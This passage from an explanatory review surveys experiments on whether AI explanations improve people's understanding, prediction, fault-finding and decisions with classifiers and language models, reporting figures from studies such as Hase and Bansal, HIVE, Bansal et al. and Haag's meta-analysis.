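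*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that also tested what people had learned. In three groups of 63, 189 people chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming a state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the correct age after each one. One group also received useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group received placebo explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. All three groups then took a test without help.

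On the test, people who had read the useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for those without explanations. The group with useful explanations clearly did better than the placebo group. Its advantage over the group without explanations was statistically significant for accuracy bonuses, but not for errors. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

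This is good evidence that satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect a real difference in learning, but the choice of questions matters. Only one of the three statements about satisfaction with the agent mentioned its explanations, while the other two were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. When people rated whether the explanations had helped, Shymanski and colleagues could establish neither that the groups differed nor that they were equivalent. People who made smaller errors also tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, with a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating. The explanations concerned a pension calculator, so the results may not carry over to a trained classifier.

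Empty explanations do not always make people more satisfied or more likely to follow an AI. The placebo group was no more satisfied with its practice session than the group without explanations. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but low-fidelity explanations than when it gave none.

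### The illusion of understanding

Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand things like bicycles until they have to explain them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using SHAP. Their classifier used seven features to predict whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each entry coloured by its Shapley value, and could load more requests or invent their own.

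Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part online without one. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The online group also rated it once before seeing any explanations.

| Average self-rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the classifier worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
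| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. People had learned something, but less than they thought. Having to write an explanation lowered the moderated group's ratings, but the online group, which spent less time on every task, remained confident until it saw the results.

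The explanations may not have caused most of this overconfidence, since the online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 without them. A rating of 4 also meant only that participants thought they knew the relative importance of the features, which someone could know and still predict badly. Even so, a researcher who stopped after the exploration stage would have reported that SHAP improved understanding, without discovering that people could answer only about a third of the questions.

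### Data scientists and their tools

Expertise does not reliably prevent this mistake. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature and can show each effect as a curve. There were six common problems for them to notice, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. This made the model's predictions jump at 38.

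On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age. One who missed it saw the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were no less confident than the others that the explanations were reasonable. They were less confident in the model, although it was the same for both groups. Few people in either group mentioned suspicions, and only 18% of all participants gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy.

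### When ratings are worth collecting

Ratings can warn a developer that people will not use an explanation. Two of the 11 data scientists made little use of their tools because the explanations lacked the content or clarity they expected. No fidelity measure would have predicted this. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful test of an explainable system may be how easily prospective users adopt it. A satisfaction rating is weaker evidence than a decision to adopt, but a developer can collect ratings using a prototype.

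People are also good at noticing confusing displays. Kaur and colleagues' participants complained that charts had incompatible scales and unexplained numbers. In the survey, people using the additive model were more confident that they understood its charts than people using SHAP, and read them more accurately, so the ratings correctly identified the clearer display. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) recommends assessing experts' satisfaction during the design cycle, when a developer can still act on such complaints.

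Satisfaction may also be part of the purpose when an institution owes someone an explanation. An applicant refused a loan does not operate the bank's classifier, so the bank can't judge the refusal notice by how well the applicant works with the classifier. It is still worth knowing, for its own sake, whether the applicant finds the notice clear and adequate. But the applicant can't check the notice's accuracy, so the bank should test its fidelity to the classifier before asking for ratings. In a trial with volunteers, the bank could also include a placebo notice stating only that the application did not meet its criteria. If volunteers rated the placebo as highly as the real notice, the bank could not attribute the real notice's rating to the reasons it gave.

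## Testing whether people can predict the classifier and find its faults

A rating records how well people think they understand a classifier. To find out whether they are right, researchers can ask them to predict its answers, or give them a defective classifier and see whether they notice the defect.

### Two kinds of prediction

Participants in a forward simulation test predict the classifier's answers to new inputs, usually after a training phase in which they study other inputs along with its answers. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input and the classifier's answer, then predict what the answer would be after a particular change to that input. The score in both tests is the share of predictions that match the classifier's output. If people score 60% without explanations and 70% with them, the explanations have added 10 percentage points.

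Suppose a participant sees the loan applicant with all three problems, the score of 0.9, and the Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The researcher asks what would happen if the applicant had no missed payment and a long job history. The participant might subtract the values for those two problems, 0.3 and 0.2, from 0.9, get 0.4, and predict an acceptance. But the classifier would refuse with a score of 0.7, because high debt alone adds 0.6. If the researcher had asked only about the missed payment, the same arithmetic would have given 0.6 and a correct prediction of refusal. The result of a counterfactual test depends on which changes the researcher chooses.

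### Four ways to score well without understanding

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They collected 2,166 predictions about classifiers that labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and classifiers that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

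In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, put them away, and predicted the classifier's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw the classifier's answer to each input and predicted its answer to an altered version. In a second round, they also saw an explanation of the original answer.

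Hase and Bansal added four controls, each of which blocks a way of scoring well without understanding the classifier. One was to give students no explanations for the inputs whose classifications they had to predict. A LIME explanation includes the classifier's estimated probability, so students could have read the answer from it.

They also measured accuracy before students saw any explanations. People can learn a lot from examples alone, and average accuracy in the forward test was already about 70% at that point. Without this baseline, a researcher might credit the explanations with all of the students' accuracy.

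As a third control, they included equal numbers of right and wrong answers by the classifier. The film-review classifier was about 81% accurate, so in an ordinary sample, a student who judged every review correctly and assumed that the classifier did too would correctly predict about 81% of its answers. In the balanced sample, this strategy would score only 50%. For the counterfactual test, they made sure that half of the alterations changed the classifier's answer, so students gained nothing by always predicting no change.

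Finally, students had to make a prediction for every input. Some explanations apply to only a few cases, and if students could skip the others, a method that explained a handful of easy cases could get a nearly perfect score.

The design still does not rule out a practice effect. Students made their second set of predictions after studying the same 16 examples twice, which could have helped them even if the explanations did not.

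### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor finds a rule under which the classifier nearly always gives the same answer. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits to the input that eventually reverses the answer. The prototype method uses a classifier that compares each input with known examples and shows the most similar one. The composite method combines the explanations from the other four.

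The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. It counts each prediction twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
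| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on income records and the prototype method's gain in counterfactual tests were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and one false positive in 20 comparisons would not be surprising. The study is better evidence that no method helped reliably in all the tests than that any particular method is useless.

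Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the classifier gave its answer. The composite explanations were among the best rated for both types of data, although they hardly improved the accuracy of students' predictions on income records. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation higher, but could not rule out a modest link.

One difficult item shows how explanations can fail to help people predict a classifier. The classifier had labelled this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the classifier labelled it negative. Students made 13 predictions with explanations, and only 7 were correct. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the altered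 review. LIME listed all three replaced words but gave them tiny weights, so students had no reason to expect that replacing them would change the label. Both explanations might have been accurate about the original review, but they lacked the information students needed to predict the label of the altered one.

### Later prediction tests

Some of Hase and Bansal's students said that by the time of the test, they found it hard to remember what they had learned. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, therefore gave participants one test item after every two training items. Their classifiers labelled hotel reviews as fake or genuine. People are only about 60% accurate at this, so participants could not do very well by judging the reviews themselves.

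Participants predicted the classifier's answer for a hotel review, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident in that answer. They had to leave the guest's opinion of the hotel unchanged. During training, participants who saw highlights based on the weight that a linear classifier gave each word reversed the classifier's answer in 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for those without highlights. In the test phase, when nobody had highlights, the figures were 16.0% for people who had trained with them and 15.0% for people who had not. A researcher who tested people only with the highlights visible would have greatly overestimated how much they had learned.

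People who had trained with highlights seemed to have learned something, since in the test phase they lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others. But they were hardly better at predicting its answers (54.5% against 53.1%). Arora and colleagues argue that editing is a more sensitive test than prediction, because someone may know that a few words matter without knowing how all the words combine.

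They also tested BERT, a neural network for text. LIME and integrated gradients, which explain one answer at a time, did not improve people's edits in the test phase. Word weights from a linear surrogate of the whole classifier improved them, perhaps because people could apply the weights to any review. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes an experiment in which people made less accurate predictions with uninformative explanations than with no explanation.

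Researchers now use counterfactual simulation for language models too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation of that question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

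The effect varied with how Hong and Roth had altered the questions. Accuracy rose by six points when they added background facts to a question but fell by two points when the older model GPT-3.5 wrote the variations. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation. The small average gain may be real, but it does not justify such a large increase in confidence.

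### Right and wrong answers about images

Users may care more about knowing when to believe a classifier than about predicting it. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) developed *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) to test this for image classifiers, and ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the agreement task, people see one answer with its explanation and judge whether the answer is correct. In the distinction task, they see explanations for four possible answers and choose the correct answer.

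The main studies used photographs of birds, because most people cannot tell similar species apart. Kim and colleagues also hid the class names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. The researchers tested GradCAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and displays it as a heat map. ProtoPNet matches parts of the image to parts of training images, and ProtoTree arranges such matches in a decision tree.

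| Explanation | Images | Correct answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

In every study, people believed more than half of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a claim that has already been made. The agreement task can't show that the explanations caused this belief, because it had no group that went without explanations. Kim and colleagues left that group out because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no basis for an answer. But the small gaps between the two columns do show that the explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong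 ones.

The distinction task makes it harder for people to simply agree with the classifier. When the classifier had identified the bird correctly, people using GradCAM chose the right answer 71.2% of the time. When it had made a mistake, they did so only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the explanations helped little in those cases.

Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four answers the classifier had given. For BagNet, people only had to find the heat map with the most evidence, since BagNet always chooses that class. Yet they identified its answer only 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the heat maps for the leading classes looked too similar.

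Some of the poor results may be due to how the test displayed the explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid the strength of each match, which is not how many of these classifiers work. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because the originals overwhelmed people in pilot studies. A full ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision points, and participants made only the last two decisions themselves.

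An explanation may also lack the information people need, however the test displays it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examined versions of such classifiers that use vision transformers, which mix information from across the image. Processing each highlighted part separately lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds by 40 points. The classifier had been using evidence from outside the parts it displayed, so even a perfectly attentive person could not have reliably predicted its answers from those parts. A poor score in a prediction test can therefore be due to low fidelity as well as to confusing displays, though this may not explain HIVE's results, because HIVE tested an older type of network.

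### Planted defects

In a fault-finding test, researchers deliberately build a defective classifier. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study took a test of this kind. For images, a common defect is a misleading background. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training images against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier sorted backgrounds containing no animals with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background instead of the animal.

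Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 methods, and the heat maps from all of them gave weight to the background. By a proxy measure, the methods had found the defect. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. Participants saw images, the classifier's answers and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the classifier for sale.

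| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (median rating) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds (median rating) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels (median rating) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people noticed that the heat maps for the background-dependent classifier highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended the classifier. They were more firmly against recommending the classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see without heat maps that its answers were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the answers in a subject they know nothing about.

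### Known and unknown defects

These testers could recognise a suspicious background when a heat map pointed to it. A defect that nobody suspects is harder to find. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a classifier for knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. If none of the X-rays the engineer inspects has a tag, no heat map can highlight one.

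The researchers trained classifiers to rely on false cues (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To check whether a classifier relied on a cue, they added the cue to images without it and counted how often the classifier switched to the associated class. They counted a classifier as defective if it switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 on their suitability for deployment. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible false cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw the training images that most influenced an answer, and some saw only the classifier's answers. Others saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes.

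| Shown to participants | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

These median ratings fell below the neutral 3 only when people had both TCAV and a warning. The heat maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the defective classifier a point lower than people who saw only its answers. But a neutral rating would not have kept it out of use. TCAV is also of limited use against unknown defects, because someone has to think of a concept before testing for it.

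Heat maps also suggested faults that classifiers did not have. When Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to images, the heat maps of normal classifiers often highlighted it, although these classifiers did not rely on it. A test that used only defective classifiers would miss this problem, and people could score well by rejecting every classifier. *DEXTER* (2025), which includes a study of written bias reports, avoids this by using classifiers trained both with and without gender bias.

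A deployment rating also depends on both whether people noticed the defect and whether they minded it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people would deploy a classifier even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants directly which features the classifier used. It sorted pictures of two invented animals by the position of their legs, but also used their colour and the shape of their blocks. Participants had to say whether each of five features was relevant, so guessing would be right half the time.

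One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's score and was right 80.8% of the time. A second group saw counterfactual pictures, which changed gradually until the classifier's answer flipped. This group was right 84.5% of the time, not significantly different from the first. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, with the relevant regions highlighted, and was right only 32.2% of the time.

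The counterfactual pictures helped more people find the colour bias (82.3%, compared with 59.2% using the grid). But they also led more people to think wrongly that the background mattered, because it changed slightly along with the relevant features. Sixt and colleagues had made the search easier for everyone by naming the five features, whereas an engineer looking for an unknown defect has no such list.

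A general warning may not be enough either. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated classifier that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each explanation consisted of five other images that the classifier supposedly treated as similar to the original. A background shared by all six images suggested that the classifier was using the background, which was irrelevant. An introductory video had warned participants that images could be too similar.

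On a 100-point scale, the average rating was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds. Participants gave higher ratings when the images matched on a relevant feature, the person's distance from the tracks (60.1 against 48.5). Müller and Klausing suggest that people may not recognise when a classifier relies on something irrelevant, though some may have noticed the repeated background and not considered it a fault.

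### Who needs to predict a classifier

Most users never have to predict a classifier's answer. A loan officer can read it on the screen, and a doctor wants to know whether a diagnosis is right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) acknowledges that success in prediction tests need not make people and AI work better together, but calls prediction a minimal requirement because explanations that cannot support it are unlikely to improve decisions. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, the people who predicted the model best did not use it better, which supports the paper's caution about prediction tests. But making prediction a minimal requirement seems too strict for some uses. A heat map that highlights a hospital tag could lead a doctor to reject one diagnosis, even if the doctor could not predict the classifier's next one.

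Developers and auditors have a better reason to need these abilities. They approve a classifier before it is used on most cases, so they have to anticipate how it will treat untested inputs. Developers also need to find faults to repair them. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they thought a classifier should not use. Even a refused loan applicant has some use for counterfactual prediction, since it would help to know whether paying off the debt would change the bank's decision.

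Developers and auditors can often run the classifier themselves, so an explanation helps them only if it reveals something they would miss by looking at the classifier's outputs. Sixt and colleagues note that people often find biases without explanations. Twitter users, for instance, discovered from the cropped images alone that the site's image-cropping program favoured white people over people of colour.

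## Measuring decisions made with the classifier's help

A loan officer who uses the bank's classifier has to decide whether to follow each recommendation. An explanation helps the officer if it leads to better decisions. Researchers can measure this by giving people cases with known answers and counting how many they get right.

### Three conditions

In the usual experiment, some people decide alone, some see the classifier's recommendation, and some see the recommendation with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the decisions of the last two groups. Comparing people who saw an explanation with people who decided alone would also include the benefit of the recommendation.

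The scores of people who decide alone are still useful, because they help show whether it makes sense to combine people and classifier. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with a classifier's explained recommendations, but the classifier alone was right 87.0% of the time. In every study the paper tabulated, the model alone did better than people working with it.

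Bansal and colleagues use the term "complementary performance" for a team that is more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024) call this "synergy", and use "augmentation" for a team that is more accurate than the person alone. Augmentation may be enough where the law requires a person to make the decision. But it is easy to achieve when the classifier is much more accurate than the person, because the person only has to copy the classifier's answers.

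### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measure over-reliance as the percentage of wrong recommendations that people accept. For example, if people accept 8 out of 20 wrong recommendations, over-reliance is 40%.

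This percentage needs to be compared with the rate expected from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, someone who ignored the classifier and tossed a coin would agree with half of its wrong recommendations. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore used questions with four possible answers, which lowers that rate to 25%.

To find out whether a recommendation changed someone's mind, researchers can ask for a decision before and after showing it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when the person and the classifier disagree at first and one of them is right:

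| First decision | Recommendation | Person switches | Person does not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives one rate, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas:

relative AI reliance = correct switches / cases where the person was wrong at first and the classifier was right

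relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch / cases where the person was right at first and the classifier was wrong

Suppose a loan officer is wrong at first on 20 cases that the classifier gets right, and switches to the classifier's answer on 15 of them. The officer's relative AI reliance is 75%. The officer is also right at first on 10 cases that the classifier gets wrong, and keeps the right answer on 4 of them, so relative self-reliance is 40%. Someone who always followed the classifier would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, so neither rate is much use without the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

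When the person and the classifier agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person would have followed the recommendation, so these cases do not count towards either rate. Asking people to decide before they see the advice can also change how they use it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, the harm from showing the model's formula disappeared when people first wrote down their own estimates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across different subjects.

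### The same behaviour with a better or worse classifier

Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people follow 85% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always gives the right answer, so people's scores can be calculated from these rates. The table shows those scores, and what they would be if people behaved the same way with a classifier that was right on only 60 cases.

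| Classifier right on | Explanations | Correct decisions when the classifier is right | Correct decisions when it is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | No | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% |
| 80 of 100 | Yes | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% |
| 60 of 100 | No | 51 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 75% |
| 60 of 100 | Yes | 57 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 73% |

The explanations improve decisions with the better classifier and worsen them with the other, although people respond to them in the same way in both cases. Explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to follow a right recommendation and 20 points more likely to follow a wrong one, so the gains and losses cancel out when the classifier is right two-thirds of the time. A researcher could get either result by choosing test cases on which the classifier is right more or less often than that.

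With the better classifier, explanations raised the score because people agreed with the classifier more often and it was usually right. People did not get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Without explanations, they were 45 percentage points more likely to follow a right recommendation than a wrong one, and with explanations the gap was only 35 points.

Whether people using a classifier score higher than both people alone and the classifier alone depends on how well people do without it. Suppose they score 84% with its help, and the classifier scores less than that alone. If people score 78% alone, the combination does better than either, but if they score 88% alone, they would do better without the classifier.

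Some studies report only how often people agree with the classifier, but the same rate of agreement can occur with very different levels of accuracy. In the example, people with explanations follow 88% of the better classifier's recommendations, so their accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 92%, depending on which ones they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case. If a classifier is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

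Real people might behave differently with the two classifiers. If they learned after each case whether the recommendation was right, they would probably trust the worse classifier less.

### A classifier about as accurate as people

Bansal and colleagues wanted a test in which a person and the classifier together had a good chance of beating either alone, so they chose cases on which the classifier was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The classifier was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. People judging reviews earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the classifier.

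The comparison group saw each recommendation with the classifier's confidence, such as 62.7%. It is harder for explanations to improve on this than on the recommendation alone, because the confidence already helps people identify doubtful recommendations.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the classifier's recommendation and confidence. Adding LIME highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Results were similar on the other tasks. With every kind of help, people and the classifier together were more accurate than either alone, but no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence.

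Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for the second most likely answer, either every time or only when the classifier's confidence was low. Neither version significantly improved accuracy. Replacing the automatic highlights with phrases chosen by one of the researchers did not significantly improve it either, although more participants rated these explanations as useful (53% compared with 38% on beer reviews). Poor highlighting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that explanations failed to help.

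The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, these explanations instead made people about 5% more accurate when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot its mistakes on book reviews, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

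### The average effect across studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which used classification tasks and measured how often people made the correct decision. It excludes studies that gave the same person several kinds of help in turn, because practice under one condition can affect performance under the next. It also excludes studies in which people predicted the classifier's output.

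Haag reports standardised mean differences. Each is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a difference of 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained recommendation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
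| Explained recommendation against recommendation alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Receiving both the recommendation and the explanation improved decisions by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (4,589 participants), but by only 0.09 compared with the recommendation alone (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the recommendation. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the explanation would add less than one point.

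Even this small effect may be an overestimate. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in the 17 studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, 0.11 in the 12 that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Researchers often didn't explain how they had assigned people to groups, or they excluded participants after assigning them. After Haag removed the high-risk studies, the average effect was no longer statistically significant. The results of the low-risk studies are consistent with a small average benefit but make a large one unlikely.

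The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. But the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately helpful or moderately harmful on average. Haag's result is therefore weak evidence that all types work equally well, but it does mean that a developer can't expect to improve decisions just by switching types.

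Large effects in opposite directions can also average out to a small one, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Haag pooled people's overall accuracy and did not separate right recommendations from wrong ones. He also could not test whether the effect depended on the classifier's accuracy, because too few studies reported the necessary measures or the measures varied too little. The worked example suggests that the classifier's accuracy could matter a good deal. Only some of the studies showed the comparison group the classifier's confidence.

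Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, covering a wider range of tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation had no significant effect.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better than the AI alone, the team beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

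Explanations may be more useful when people can learn from their mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same results and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants received explanations without this feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.31. When they received both, the teams did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

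This is a correlation between studies, since none of them varied feedback experimentally. Feedback is also not always enough, because Bansal and colleagues gave it after every review and still found no benefit from explanations over showing the classifier's confidence. Many jobs do not provide feedback. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have.

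### Medical students and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how explanations affect medical students, using 257 students in their fourth to sixth years. Each student read 15 cases and chose among five possible treatments. The students then saw advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, half of them with the model's written reasoning and half without. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the cases in the question bank, and the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

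Before and after receiving the advice, students divided 100 points among the five treatments according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. Khanna and colleagues use the number of points students gave the correct treatment as their main measure of accuracy, so a score of 90 does not mean that students chose correctly 90% of the time.

| Student's first choice | Advice | Points on the correct treatment, without explanation | With explanation |
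|---|---|---|---|
| All students | Right | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. Since the advice was right in about 73% of cases, the average gain was 3.3 points. If students' behaviour stayed the same, explanations would do harm on average only if the model were right less than about 44% of the time.

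Despite the average gain, explanations made some decisions worse. Among students who had first favoured the correct treatment, explaining wrong advice lowered the points they gave that treatment by 14.4. But even when wrong advice came without an explanation, these students left only 35.7 points on the correct treatment, so removing explanations would have reduced over-reliance but not come close to eliminating it.

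Explanations also made students more certain of their answers, including when the advice was wrong. Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to a language model's ability to write equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers. If the reasoning is equally good for both, students can't use its quality to tell right answers from wrong ones.

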